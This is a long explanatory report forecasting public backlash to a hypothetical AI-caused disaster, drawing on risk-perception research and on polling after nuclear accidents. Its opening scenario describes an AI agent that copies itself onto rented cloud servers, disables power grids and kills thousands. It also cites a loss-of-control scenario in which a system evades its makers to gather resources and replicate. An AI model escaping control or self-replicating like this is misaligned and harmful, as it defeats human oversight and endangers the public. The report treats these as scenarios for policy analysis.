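# How the public would react to a disaster caused by AI

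## What is being forecast, and from what evidence

An AI-caused disaster is an event with deaths or large-scale destruction in which an AI system's own actions are a main cause. The term also includes a failed attempt by an AI to seize control. By December 2026 no AI system had caused a disaster with mass casualties, so nobody had observed how the public reacts to one. Campaigners, academics and AI companies have made conflicting forecasts. Some expect a backlash (a broad turn against a technology and its makers) that would nearly stop AI development. Others expect a few weeks of alarm and then a return to normal, or even a faster race to develop AI.

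Suppose one January an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision, copies itself from a company's test environment onto rented cloud computers. As it spreads to more machines, it disables the control systems of several electricity companies, and much of the American Midwest loses power for nine days. Four thousand people die, mostly from cold or because medical equipment in their homes stops working. The company testing the agent at first blames foreign hackers. Six weeks later, federal investigators conclude that the agent acted without anyone's instructions, but a few well-known experts disagree.

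This report forecasts whether people would demand a ban on AI and whether they would vote differently in November. It also forecasts whether they would turn against the engineers who built the agent, or against anyone who works for an AI company, and how much of the anger would be left two years later.

The case is invented, but AI companies are planning for something close to it. Executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are privately working through scenarios for a public and political revolt (Curi, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, 2026). They think the most likely trigger is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many insiders expected a major event within six to twelve months, though OpenAI said its own exercises do not treat any scenario as inevitable. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern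 AI, gave a similar timeframe in an interview with the Guardian (Booth, *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*, 2026). He called the coming event AI's Chernobyl and thought it might be enough to make people pay attention (InternetUA, *«На нас чекає свій Чорнобиль»*, 2026). His remark about people paying attention is a forecast about the public, and it needs different evidence from a forecast about AI.

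### What "backlash" covers

The word runs together at least six outcomes:

- Opinion is what people answer when a pollster asks whether AI is dangerous or whether the government should restrict it.
- Salience is how much the issue weighs with them when they vote, protest or say what matters most.
- Protest means marches, petitions, boycotts and blockades.
- Law includes a moratorium (a halt for a set time or until conditions are met), a permanent ban, and a phase-out, which ends the use of a technology over a period of years. It also includes milder steps such as licensing and liability.
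- Votes are gains and losses for parties and candidates that voters would not have produced without the disaster.
- Treatment of workers runs from awkward dinner parties to threats and violence.

Opinion, salience, protest, legislation, voting and threats can change separately because each depends on different people and takes a different amount of effort. Telling a pollster that AI frightens you takes almost none. AI competes with other issues for voters' attention, so a voter can sincerely want AI stopped and still choose a candidate based on rent and wages. A march needs somebody to organise it. Legislators can draft and pass a law when public opinion has hardly changed, or do neither when the public overwhelmingly wants one. Elections bundle many issues together, and if both parties take the same position on AI, a voter who is angry about it can't express that by choosing between them.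 A few hundred hostile people in a country of more than 300 million would never show up in a poll, but their threats could change daily life at an AI laboratory.

The outcomes also fade at different speeds. Three quantities describe how opinion changes over time: the baseline (the level before the disaster), the initial shift (the change between the last survey before it and the first one after) and retention (the share of that shift that remains at a stated later date). If support for a moratorium were 40% before the blackout, 60% just after it and 45% two years later, the initial shift would be 20 points and the two-year retention would be 25%. But a statute stays in force until somebody repeals it, so three months of public anger can lead to rules that last for decades.

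### The comparison events

Six disasters supply most of the comparisons:

- Three Mile Island, 1979: a nuclear reactor in Pennsylvania partly melted down and released a little radioactive gas, with no death that anyone has conclusively tied to it.
- Bhopal, 1984: a pesticide plant in India, run by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, leaked toxic gas over a sleeping city and killed thousands.
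- Chernobyl, 1986: a reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded and spread radioactive fallout across much of Europe.
- Mad cow disease (BSE), 1996: the British government, after years of reassurance about beef, announced that a fatal brain disease in cattle had probably passed to humans.
- Fukushima, 2011: an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling at a Japanese nuclear plant, three reactors melted down, and more than 100,000 people left their homes.
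- COVID-19, from 2019: a new virus caused a pandemic with between 15 and 35 million extra deaths worldwide, by the figures in *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, and its origin remains in dispute.

The size of the response to a disaster does not depend only on how many people die. Three Mile Island caused no immediate deaths but became a turning point for the nuclear power industry. COVID-19 killed millions, yet, as *Warning Shots* points out, governments afterward did surprisingly little of the obvious preparation for the next pandemic, such as stockpiling protective equipment or monitoring wastewater.

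Six cases is a small sample, and three of them concern nuclear power, which people rate unusually high on dread risk, the degree to which a hazard feels uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and imposed on them. The sample also suffers from selection bias, because writers choose disasters that people still talk about and forget the ones that changed nothing. Other kinds of evidence fill some of the gaps. Repeated surveys measure opinion before and after a disaster, though mostly for nuclear power. Experiments let researchers change who is to blame while holding everything else fixed, but the participants are only reading about an invented event. Polls on AI can provide only a baseline of opinion before a disaster.

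### The dispute over warning shots

People in AI circles mostly debate public reaction in terms of "warning shots", alarming but survivable AI incidents that some expect to prompt action. Political scientists have an older and broader term, "focusing event", for a sudden, harmful and widely known event that puts a problem on the political agenda. The term does not imply that any particular response will follow.

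People who expect a disaster to lead to restrictions on AI cite the history of nuclear power. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, a 2022 essay, disputes the claim that the world would shrug off an AI disaster as it shrugged off COVID-19. It argues that a pandemic looks like an act of nature and leaves people only dull institutional failures to be angry about, whereas a reactor accident gives the public, the press and politicians an industry to blame. According to the essay, activists won such heavy regulation after Three Mile Island that new American reactors became uneconomic. Because large technology companies are already unpopular, it expects politicians to compete in condemning them, the company responsible to shut down its AI research, and Congress to create a regulator like the Food and Drug Administration. An April 2025 article in Just Security also uses the comparison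 with nuclear power to warn the AI industry. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) argues more generally that public alarm over new technologies has tended to increase demands for government intervention.

The nuclear parallel is weaker than it looks, partly because American utilities were already cancelling reactors before 1979. Readers who replied to the 2022 essay raised other objections. One was that restrictions fell on civilian power stations and left weapons programmes largely alone, so an AI backlash might burden consumer products while advanced research continued. Another was that a country can prevent meltdowns at home by banning reactors, but a domestic ban on AI would not stop a foreign laboratory from releasing software worldwide. One reader agreed that a large disaster would bring strong regulation, but thought small ones much more likely and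 doubted that a small one would have any effect. The histories of countries that did and did not give up nuclear power can test the central claim, because they show whether an accident was enough by itself to make a country give it up, or whether there also had to be an existing movement and a weak industry.

The sceptics make three separate predictions, and it helps to keep them apart.

*Warning Shots* lists eight conditions that an incident must meet to produce effective restraint. It must be likely to happen, and to happen early enough to matter. It must be visceral, sudden and unexpected. People must attribute it to AI and respond with hostility to AI development rather than enthusiasm. A workable policy must also be ready. An AI-assisted pandemic would be visceral enough but might fail on attribution, and it could easily increase demand for AI in medicine. An attack on infrastructure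 would be more visceral. The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, did no physical damage, but it caused queues and panic buying and drew in the White House. Attacks that actually cut power in Ukraine made little impression abroad. But companies can also use such attacks to argue for AI. After a 2025 hacking campaign that used its own product, Anthropic argued that the abilities behind the attack also make its models crucial for defence.

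*Will there be warning shots?*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, extends this argument. It argues that any AI clumsy enough to cause a survivable disaster will be far less capable than the superintelligence it warns about, so companies can present the disaster as somebody else's problem. If a terrorist tricks a model into helping with a bioweapon, a company can reply that a smarter model would have spotted the trick. Both works come from people who want AI development halted now, which gives them a reason to tell readers not to wait for a disaster. But the argument does not depend on their motive, and it can be tested by experiments on whether such explanations shift anger away from the developer, and by the public's response to the AI incidents of 2026.

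Another prediction is that the parties would quarrel. The same site notes that research on making viruses more dangerous continued almost unchecked after COVID-19, even though scientists could not rule out a laboratory leak, and suggests that politicisation may have made the problem harder to fix. The corporate planners in Curi's report assume that Democrats would quickly try to shut AI down but run into difficulties, including splits in their own party. They also expect some of the public to be angry at President Trump for his reluctance to regulate. One Democratic aide was more hopeful and pointed to cooperation during COVID-19 and the 2008 financial crisis. Congress did pass COVID-19 relief almost unanimously in March 2020, but within months the parties were divided over masks. Relevant evidence includes elections held after earlier technology disasters and polls showing whether views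 on AI already follow party lines.

The remaining prediction is that a disaster would start a race to build AI faster, and the usual precedent is Sputnik. On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite into orbit. Most Americans had known vaguely about Soviet bombs and missiles without much alarm, but the satellite frightened them. In less than a year Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which gave large sums to schools and universities, and by 1959 the budget of the National Science Foundation had tripled. Fear of Soviet technology had led the United States to develop more of its own. US officials already make a similar argument about AI, saying that slowing down would give China an edge, as Common Dreams noted after an OpenAI incident in July 2026.

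Tan (2025) formalizes the race argument in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which models two competitors racing to deploy human-level AI when a failure would ruin both. In a much simplified version, let *V* be the winner's prize, *q* the chance of ruin and *D* the loss to each side if ruin occurs. Deploying first is worth (1 − *q*)*V* − *qD*. Coming second is worth −*qD*, because it brings no prize but the same exposure to ruin. The difference is (1 − *q*)*V*, which does not depend on *D*. With a prize of 100, a one-in-five chance of ruin and a loss of 1,000, going first is worth −120 and going second −200, so a rational competitor deploys despite an expected loss. Tan calls the range of conditions in which this happens the suicide region, and it widens as *D* grows. Both sides may learn from a warning shot that *D* is large, but the prize stays the same, and Tan concludes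 that the warning shot will not slow the race.

The result assumes that the rival will deploy regardless. If both could stop, each would get zero instead of −120. Tan also finds that the suicide region disappears when the law makes a developer privately liable for a large enough sum, which is twice *D* in the two-player game. Frightened voters could press for such a law. The model therefore gives good reason to doubt that a disaster would make companies restrain themselves, but much weaker reason to doubt that a hostile public could restrain them. The evidence on self-restraint is also mixed. OpenAI's chief executive said that the July 2026 breach involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face forced the company to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

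In the imagined blackout, an American company loses control of its agent on the American power grid. That looks more like Three Mile Island, a domestic company's failure, than like Sputnik, a rival's success that hurt nobody. If the agent were Chinese, or if a foreign government had used it as a weapon, the Sputnik pattern would be much more plausible. *Warning Shots* makes the related point that in wartime the public would direct at the enemy the anger it might otherwise direct at the technology.

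Both camps agree that preparation is valuable. The United States responded to the attacks of September 2001 partly by invading Iraq, which had little to do with them. *Will there be warning shots?* attributes this to officials who already wanted to topple the Iraqi government. Politicians who already wanted a ban on superintelligence could use a modest AI disaster in the same way. AI companies seem to have drawn the same lesson. Curi found their executives hurrying to educate members of Congress in the hope of shaping the laws that would follow a first catastrophe. The organisations that exist before a disaster, and what they are asking for, are therefore also evidence about the reaction to it.

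### How an AI disaster could differ

Unlike a nuclear reactor, an AI agent can make plans and act on its own. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes a loss-of-control scenario in which a system evades its makers and gathers resources in order to copy itself and gain power. Such an event might have no clear end. After Three Mile Island, officials could eventually announce that the reactor was stable, but after the imagined blackout nobody could be sure that every copy of the system was gone, so fear might last longer. The company could also say that the AI acted on its own, and whether the public would accept that excuse is an open question.

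AI is also in use nearly everywhere. Unlike nuclear reactors, AI models are something people use themselves, and many of those angry after the blackout would have used one that morning, at work or at home. Curi's planners expect the economy's reliance on AI investment to make any slowdown painful. They also note that anybody can already download capable open-weight models (models whose internal parameters are public), and no government can recall those. Dependence on AI could weaken demands for a complete ban, but people could still be very angry at particular companies.

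An AI disaster may also have no single physical site. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) describes a scenario in which an unreleased model copies itself to rented cloud computers, and raises the questions of who would detect it, which agency would be in charge and what legal powers could stop it. Nuclear accidents happened at particular plants, so protesters had somewhere to gather and people far away could feel fairly safe. An AI disaster might frighten people equally across the country and leave protesters with no obvious place to go. They could gather at data centres, which were already among the main targets of hostility to AI, along with job losses, deepfakes and electricity bills, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

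Doubt about whether AI caused the disaster could matter most. Everybody knew that the Chernobyl disaster happened at a reactor, but The Progressive's *An AI Threat Looms and We Are Not Prepared* (2026) argues that an AI catastrophe, unlike an oil spill, might go unrecognised until it was too late. When a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, investigators did not immediately establish whether AI had played any part. A pathogen designed with AI help might carry no trace of that help, and the company whose model helped might have kept no record of the conversation, or might prefer to hide it. One reply to the 2022 essay imagines a nuclear warhead exploding in a city. In its scenario, some experts blame an AI that broke into the control systems, while others blame human hackers, terrorists or an accident. A year later, the evidence that an AI was responsible is fairly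 convincing, but some experts still disagree, the story has left the news, and nobody knows which AI it was.

Investigators might never fully explain a disaster, even if no one disputed that AI caused it. *Will there be warning shots?* contrasts AI with the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, which engineers traced to probable faults in wiring and cooling lines because they understood every part of the spacecraft. Developers cannot yet examine a large AI model in that way. But public reaction depends on what people believe about the cause, and they may settle on an answer long before any inquiry reaches one.

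## Ratings studies of which risks people dread

How strongly people react to a disaster also depends on what kind of danger they think they face. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied this by asking people to rate many hazards, from bicycles to nuclear reactors, on the same scales and looking for the dimensions behind the ratings. They developed this method, called the psychometric paradigm, partly to predict how the public would respond to new technologies and to accidents. Researchers have now applied it to AI.

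### From 30 hazards to a map

The method began partly as a reply to the engineer Chauncey Starr, who argued in 1969 that a society's past behaviour reveals which risks it accepts. He concluded from historical data that people tolerate about 1,000 times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from imposed hazards that bring the same benefit. In *How safe is safe enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people directly instead. Participants compared the risks of 30 activities and technologies, giving the one they thought least risky a score of 10 and scoring the rest in proportion. They also judged whether society should take serious action, such as passing a law, to reduce each risk or could tolerate more of it.

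Participants then rated each item on nine scales, which are listed in the review *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* (Clahsen, van Kamp and colleagues, 2018). Six of the scales covered whether people take the risk voluntarily, how soon it harms them, how well they understand it, how well scientists understand it, whether those exposed can control it, and how new it is. The other three covered whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people can think about it calmly, and how severe the consequences are.

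Each hazard ended up with an average rating on nine scales, many of which overlapped. For example, hazards that people rated as voluntary also tended to be rated as controllable and well known. Factor analysis is a statistical technique that replaces overlapping measures with a few underlying factors. Applied to these ratings, it repeatedly produced the same two factors, dread risk and unknown risk, for laypeople and experts and for different sets of hazards. Some studies also found a third factor, the number of people exposed.

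The psychologist Paul Slovic's *Perception of risk* (*Science*, 1987) popularized the resulting map, which has dread on one axis and unknown risk on the other. In *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein place nuclear reactors, radioactive waste and DNA technology high on both. Nerve gas and dams are high on dread, but people feel they understand them. Microwave ovens and water chlorination are low on dread but high on unknown risk, and bicycles and power mowers are low on both.

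Dread matters most for politics, because the more dread a hazard evoked, the riskier laypeople judged it and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' judgments mostly followed the expected number of deaths per year. Laypeople could estimate annual deaths reasonably well when asked to, so ignorance of the death tolls does not fully explain why they disagreed with experts. They also counted other things as risk, such as the potential for catastrophe and the threat to future generations. After the imagined blackout, it would probably not calm anybody to hear from an official that American roads kill about ten times as many people every year.

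### Accidents as signals

Analysts have often estimated the social cost of an accident from its death toll. A common formula is *N*^α, where *N* is the number of deaths and α is greater than 1, so that one large accident counts for more than many small ones with the same total deaths. With α = 1.5, an accident that kills 100 people counts as much as 1,000 accidents that kill one person each. For Three Mile Island, such a formula gives a cost of about zero, far less than the accident cost the nuclear industry.

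Slovic and colleagues explained the difference by an accident's signal value, meaning how much people learn from it about the chance of similar or worse accidents. People learn nothing about other buses when one skids on ice, but when a new car crashes because its steering was badly designed, they learn that every car of that model has the same flaw.

In a small test of the idea, twenty-one women rated ten invented accidents that differed in death toll and in how much they revealed. The women attributed more suffering to accidents with more deaths. Three other ratings depended on what the accident revealed and were unrelated to the death toll: how worried the women would be, how many people should hear about the accident, and how much money should go into preventing a repeat.

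In another study, 78 students rated 30 hazards by how much an accident that killed one or two people would serve as a warning to society. These ratings correlated 0.58 with dread, 0.71 with unknown risk and 0.92 with the two combined. Together, the two dimensions account for about 85% of the variation in the ratings among hazards.

These results only weakly support the famous claim that signal value predicts the public reaction better than the death toll. The students' signal ratings correlated 0.94 with how serious they thought an accident would be, but the same students gave both ratings, and the study didn't measure political action such as voting or protesting. The researchers held the death toll constant in that study, so only the 21 women's answers can help show whether deaths matter less than signal value.

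If the claim is roughly right, some small AI disasters would matter much more than others. An agent that escaped from a laboratory and killed three people would suggest that other agents could escape too, while a delivery robot that ran over three people because of a broken brake would suggest very little about AI.

### How fear spreads

People answer these questionnaires alone, and in 1982 the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky objected that such studies ignore the social processes that determine which risks a society fears. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues tried to account for these processes in *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988). In their framework, news of an event passes through "stations" such as scientists, journalists, activists, public agencies and groups of friends. Each station selects part of the message, interprets it and passes on a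 changed version, so alarm can grow or shrink along the way.

The public's reaction to a risk depends partly on how much information there is about it, how much people dispute that information, how dramatic it is and what it brings to mind. During the Three Mile Island accident, a report that a hydrogen bubble could blow the head off the reactor within two days increased fear around the world. Indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt were serious, well-documented dangers that attracted comparatively little public interest, which Kasperson and colleagues call attenuation.

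The damage can also reach companies that did nothing wrong. When Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or, rival French cheesemakers at first celebrated, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, from all producers, then fell by more than a quarter. Slovic and colleagues report a suggestion by the psychologists Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky that fear spreads to whatever seems similar. After somebody poisoned capsules of the painkiller Tylenol, people appeared to become afraid of other over-the-counter drugs but not of foods, which were just as easy to poison. The public calls chatbots, driverless cars and autonomous weapons "AI", so an accident with one might hurt them all.

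Kasperson and colleagues expect disputes among experts to strengthen the public's reaction, because people conclude that nobody understands the hazard, trust officials less and, if they were already afraid, become more so. That reasoning fits disputes about how dangerous something is better than disputes about whether it was involved at all, so doubt about whether AI caused a disaster could still weaken the reaction. Reassurance can also backfire. When regulators say that a contaminant in the water supply is a very low risk compared with others, people may conclude that the regulators do not care about those it will harm.

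The framework's weakness is that it can explain either amplification or attenuation in hindsight. Kasperson and colleagues left open whether a full theory could ever predict particular public responses.

Timur Kuran, an economist, and Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, describe a more specific mechanism, the availability cascade. Somebody expresses a fear, others repeat it, and it comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that the process can amplify true warnings as readily as false ones. His example is Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about the race to superintelligence. Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for a similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024. Lichtenberg attributes the difference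 partly to the audience having turned against data centres in the meantime, but notes that cascades often start for arbitrary reasons, such as which accounts share a post first. Two similar AI disasters could therefore produce very different reactions.

### Where AI falls on the map

*Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024) introduced the Basel Risk Norms, which rate 1,004 sources of risk, including AI and nuclear energy, on the nine scales. The analysis looks for patterns across all the ratings, so it helps explain why people call something risky but doesn't settle whether they dread AI more than nuclear energy.

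The patterns only partly support the classic map. Together the nine scales predict 81.8% of the variation in perceived risk, but most of that comes from one component, which reflects dread and fatality and correlates 0.82 with perceived risk. The second component explains barely more than the third, fourth or fifth. It also does not match unknown risk, because newness and lack of knowledge are related at least as strongly to the main component. This makes it hard to say how much AI's novelty adds to fear on its own. The prediction improved to 91.0% when Hussain and colleagues added data on which words people associate with each risk, so the nine scales evidently do not capture everything that makes a thing feel risky.

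*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany. Each participant rated 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years. They rated each statement for likelihood, personal risk, benefit and overall value, and the researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

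| Within ten years, AI … | Risk: public | Risk: experts | Likelihood: public | Likelihood: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 68 | 78 | 68 | 91 |
| determines warfare | 66 | 72 | 24 | 40 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 57 | 44 | 18 | −24 |
| destroys humanity | 42 | 31 | −20 | −76 |
| carries out medical diagnoses | 21 | 5 | 47 | 79 |
| Average of all 71 statements | 35 | 19 | 13 | 25 |

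The public rated loss of control as more likely than not, while the experts thought it unlikely. An escaped agent might therefore have surprised the experts more than the public, at least at the time of the survey, before the incidents of 2026. The public also rated the destruction of humanity as a smaller personal risk than AI supervision of private life, which scored 67. That order would be strange if people had thought through what the statements meant. Brauner and colleagues accept that such brief scenarios capture quick feelings more than careful judgments.

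They also used regression to estimate how perceived risk and benefit combine into an overall verdict. For the public, the result is approximately:

value = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

The public gives benefit 1.95 times as much weight as risk. The ratio is higher for experts, at 3.19, mainly because they give risk only about half as much weight as the public does.

If a disaster raised perceived risk by 30 points and left perceived benefit unchanged, the average verdict would fall by about 11 points, from −20 to −31. If perceived benefit also fell by 30 points, the verdict would fall by 32 points. These figures only illustrate the possible effect, because differences between people at one time do not show how the same people would change their minds. But they suggest that a disaster would damage AI's reputation more if it also made AI seem less useful, though people who rely on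 AI at work may still see its benefits.

Comparing statements instead of people lowers the ratio of benefit's weight to risk's weight to about 1.4 for the public and 1.6 for experts. The ratio may also vary by country. In *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) found that 60 Chinese participants gave risk and benefit almost equal weight, while 52 Germans gave benefit about twice as much weight as risk. Those samples are too small and unrepresentative to establish a national difference, but they are a reason not to assume that the German weights apply in the United States.

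### Two invented disasters compared

The scales can help compare a fast, visible attack with a slow failure of infrastructure. In the imagined blackout, an AI agent causes 4,000 deaths in nine days. A slow failure might involve an AI system that controls the chemicals at several hundred water utilities. A gradual error lets the water corrode old pipes, and lead from the pipes contributes to 4,000 deaths from heart disease over three years before epidemiologists notice.

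The scores below run from 1 to 7, and higher scores mean more dread or less knowledge. They are guesses made for illustration, not survey results.

| Scale | Blackout | Water |
|---|---|---|
| Evokes dread | 7 | 4 |
| Kills many people at once | 6 | 3 |
| Has fatal consequences | 5 | 4 |
| Is beyond the control of those exposed | 6 | 5 |
| Is involuntary | 7 | 7 |
| **Dread risk (average)** | **6.2** | **4.6** |
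| Is unknown to those exposed | 5 | 7 |
| Is unknown to science | 6 | 4 |
| Is new | 7 | 5 |
| Has delayed effects | 2 | 7 |
| **Unknown risk (average)** | **5.0** | **5.75** |

Assume that the average hazard scores 4 on both dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1. The correlations from the student study can then serve as rough weights:

signal value = 0.58 × (dread − 4) + 0.71 × (unknown − 4)

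The blackout scores 2.0 and the water failure 1.6. The gap is small because delay counts towards unknown risk. Without the delay scale, the scores would be 2.7 and 1.3. The students were judging accidents with one or two deaths, so their answers are weak evidence about an accident with 4,000 deaths.

Social amplification should widen the gap. The blackout would produce nine days of pictures from dark cities and freezing homes, while the lead poisoning would produce a statistical paper. Most of the bereaved families would never know whether the water was to blame, and the poisoning might remain a subject for specialists, as radon has. A sudden announcement could change that, as the British government's announcement about mad cow disease did in 1996. So could evidence that the company had hidden the problem, since Kasperson and colleagues list the suspicion that managers are concealing risks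 among the messages with high signal value. The blackout should still provoke a stronger reaction, but a slow failure with a cover-up could come close.

### Tests of the method

Averages can hide differences between people, so Slovic and colleagues reanalysed the answers of 95 laypeople to see how much this mattered. Across hazards, perceived risk correlated 0.81 with the wish to reduce the risk, but across people rating the same hazard, the average correlation was only 0.43. The correlation across people between dread and perceived risk reached 0.20 for only 13 of the 30 hazards. Careless answers and near-agreement about some hazards could explain part of the drop, but the people who dread a hazard most are not reliably the ones who rate it riskiest.

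Demographics also explain little of why some people see more risk in AI than others. In the German survey, older people saw more risk and people comfortable with new technology saw less, but age and gender together explained only about 4% of the differences, according to Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*.

The dimensions can change with the hazard. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) examined Americans' ratings of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. Catastrophic impact, dread and fatality belonged to the dread dimension for all four subjects, but for two of them, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a separate third factor. Ratings of AI could split in the same way. An agent that copied itself around the world without hurting anyone would be out of control but not deadly, so predictions that treat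 control as part of dread might be wrong about the public's reaction.

How people rate a risk also may not match how they behave. Somebody can give AI the highest score for dread and use it an hour later, although fear does sometimes change what people do, as it changed how Americans travelled after 11 September 2001. A single round of ratings can't show how long fear lasts either. Measuring that requires surveys that repeat the same question before and after a real accident.

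## Surveys before and after nuclear accidents

Pollsters rarely ask the same question shortly before a disaster, shortly after it and again over the following years, because nobody knows when a disaster is coming. The best polling of this kind is about nuclear power, with surveys before and after Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011.

### Three Mile Island

In the late 1970s the Harris polling firm regularly asked national samples of Americans whether they favoured or opposed building more nuclear power plants. Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, reported the results up to January 1980. Supporters led opponents by 26 percentage points before the Three Mile Island accident and by 1 point shortly afterwards. The lead recovered to 19 points by August 1979, then vanished in two polls in October and November, around the time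 a presidential commission published its report on the accident. By January it was back to 12 points.

Retention, the share of the initial shift that remains at a later date, can be written as:

retention = (later level − baseline) ÷ (first level after the disaster − baseline)

For the Harris question, this is (12 − 26) ÷ (1 − 26), or 56%, after nine months. In August it had been 28%.

Gallup also asked Americans whether nuclear operations should be cut back until stricter regulations were in place, a proposal similar to a moratorium on AI. In 1976, 40% said yes. The share rose to 66% just after the accident and was 55% in 1980, so 58% of the increase (15 of 26 points) remained.

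The two results agree closely, but Gallup's baseline was almost three years old when the accident happened, and opinion had been changing since then. If the true level was already 50% in early 1979, the accident would have added 16 points, of which 5 remained in 1980, and retention would be 31%. An old baseline can therefore make a disaster's effect on opinion look larger and longer-lasting than it was.

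There is good evidence of such a trend. In Harris polls, supporters of nuclear power once outnumbered opponents by three to one, but by October 1978 the ratio had fallen to two to one. *The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe* (Bauer, Gylstorff and colleagues, 2018) reviews research that dated the American decline to the mid-1970s and concluded that the Three Mile Island accident reinforced it.

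American opposition to local nuclear plants rose between 1976 and 1979, but most of that rise may have come before the Three Mile Island accident. In well-known Gallup polls, 45% of Americans opposed the construction of a nuclear plant in their area in June 1976, 60% in April 1979, days after the accident, and 73% in June 1986, after Chernobyl. Taken alone, these figures could suggest that each accident added about 15 points. But Harris had already found 56% against a local plant in October 1978, and the answers had hardly changed when CBS News and the New York Times repeated the Harris question shortly after Three Mile Island.

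Answers to other questions changed by very different amounts. A week after the accident, 30% of Americans told Harris that nuclear plants were "not so safe", only 2 points more than in October. Yet in three early national polls, between 50% and 75% rejected the idea that the accident was a freak occurrence. Perhaps many people had already assumed that such accidents could happen.

The wording of the question affected poll results more than the accident did. Across twelve questions about building more plants, opposition varied by 40 points depending on how much the pollster assured respondents of safety. Between 67% and 75% approved of a moratorium on new plants until safety questions were answered, but only 15% to 20% wanted to close every plant permanently and build no more. After an AI disaster, campaigners and companies will both be able to quote real polls that appear to contradict each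 other.

### Chernobyl

The British figures for Chernobyl have a much better baseline, because a survey happened to take place in March 1986, the month before the reactor exploded. Renn reports in *Public responses to Chernobyl* that 34% of respondents wanted more nuclear power generation, while 53% wanted to build no more stations or close the existing ones. In May the figures were 18% and 75%. Opposition rose by 22 points in two months, too quickly for a slow trend to explain.

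In West Germany, support for the domestic nuclear programme fell from 52% in 1982 to 29% shortly after the accident. It therefore kept nearly 60% of its earlier level, which is close to the American figures, though the baseline is again several years old. Support recovered by nearly 10 points within a year.

Bauer and colleagues describe a consistent pattern across Europe, in which opposition to nuclear power rose after Chernobyl and then fell back to its long-term trend. They also cite a three-wave Dutch survey by Bas Verplanken. After the accident, people came to think of nuclear risk mainly as catastrophe and to associate it with nuclear bombs, and most came to see the technology as fundamentally unsafe.

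*Chernobyl's Effects on the Perceived Risks of Nuclear Power* (McDaniels, 1988) compares how people felt about the danger before and after the accident. In early April 1986, a few weeks before it, McDaniels happened to give 22 mid-career graduate students in Pittsburgh the seven-point scales that Slovic and colleagues used. In late May he gave them to 19 other students in the same programme and to 36 other adults. Among the students, average dread of nuclear power rose from 5.36 to 5.84. Their average rating for severity, the certainty that an accident would be fatal, fell from 5.52 to 4.84, probably because few deaths had been confirmed by then.

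With samples that small, the rise in dread could easily be due to chance, and the fall in severity even more easily. But dread and severity usually rise and fall together when people compare different hazards, and here dread seems to have risen while severity fell. Similarly, people who have heard for years that AI might kill everyone could find a disaster with 4,000 deaths less deadly than they expected and still dread the technology more than before.

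Most people did little about their fear, although newspapers heavily covered some who dug up the topsoil in their gardens. In a survey of 1,965 West Germans, only 15% were convinced that the fallout would harm their own health, yet more than 70% favoured banning or at least freezing nuclear energy. Renn suggests that confusion over contradictory official advice made people angry, and that they directed part of that anger at nuclear power. If he is right, a badly managed emergency can increase opposition to a technology even among people who do not feel personally at risk.

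Renn also suggests why opinion recovered in some countries and not others. After Three Mile Island, opposition in West Germany, France, Britain and most of Scandinavia rose only briefly, and confidence returned to its earlier level or higher within a year. In Spain and Italy, where many people had no firm opinion beforehand, the public became sceptical and stayed so. Renn compares a settled opinion to an inoculation, because people already committed to supporting a technology can explain an accident away, while uncommitted people use it to choose a side.

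The early results from Chernobyl seemed to fit. Opinion changed less in France and Ireland, which had little fallout and settled views, than in West Germany and Austria, which had more fallout. Greece had comparatively little fallout but many undecided people, and opinion there changed dramatically. But Renn wrote only about a year after the accident, so his prediction that these changes would last was still untested.

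### Fukushima from a distance

Within a month of the Fukushima accident, between 21 March and 10 April 2011, the polling network WIN-Gallup International surveyed people in 47 countries. *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident* (Latré, Perko and Thijssen, 2017) analysed the answers of 23,331 people in 41 of those countries, excluding Japan. Respondents said whether they favoured or opposed nuclear energy as one of the ways to provide electricity for the world, and then what their view had been before the earthquake. In their answers, support fell from 51% before the earthquake to 46.5% after it.

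The changes varied widely by country. Support fell by 14 points in China, 12 in South Korea and 1 in Colombia, and did not fall in Spain. The largest fall, 19 points, was in Iraq, far from Japan. Support rose by 20 points in Morocco, which Latré and colleagues excluded as an outlier.

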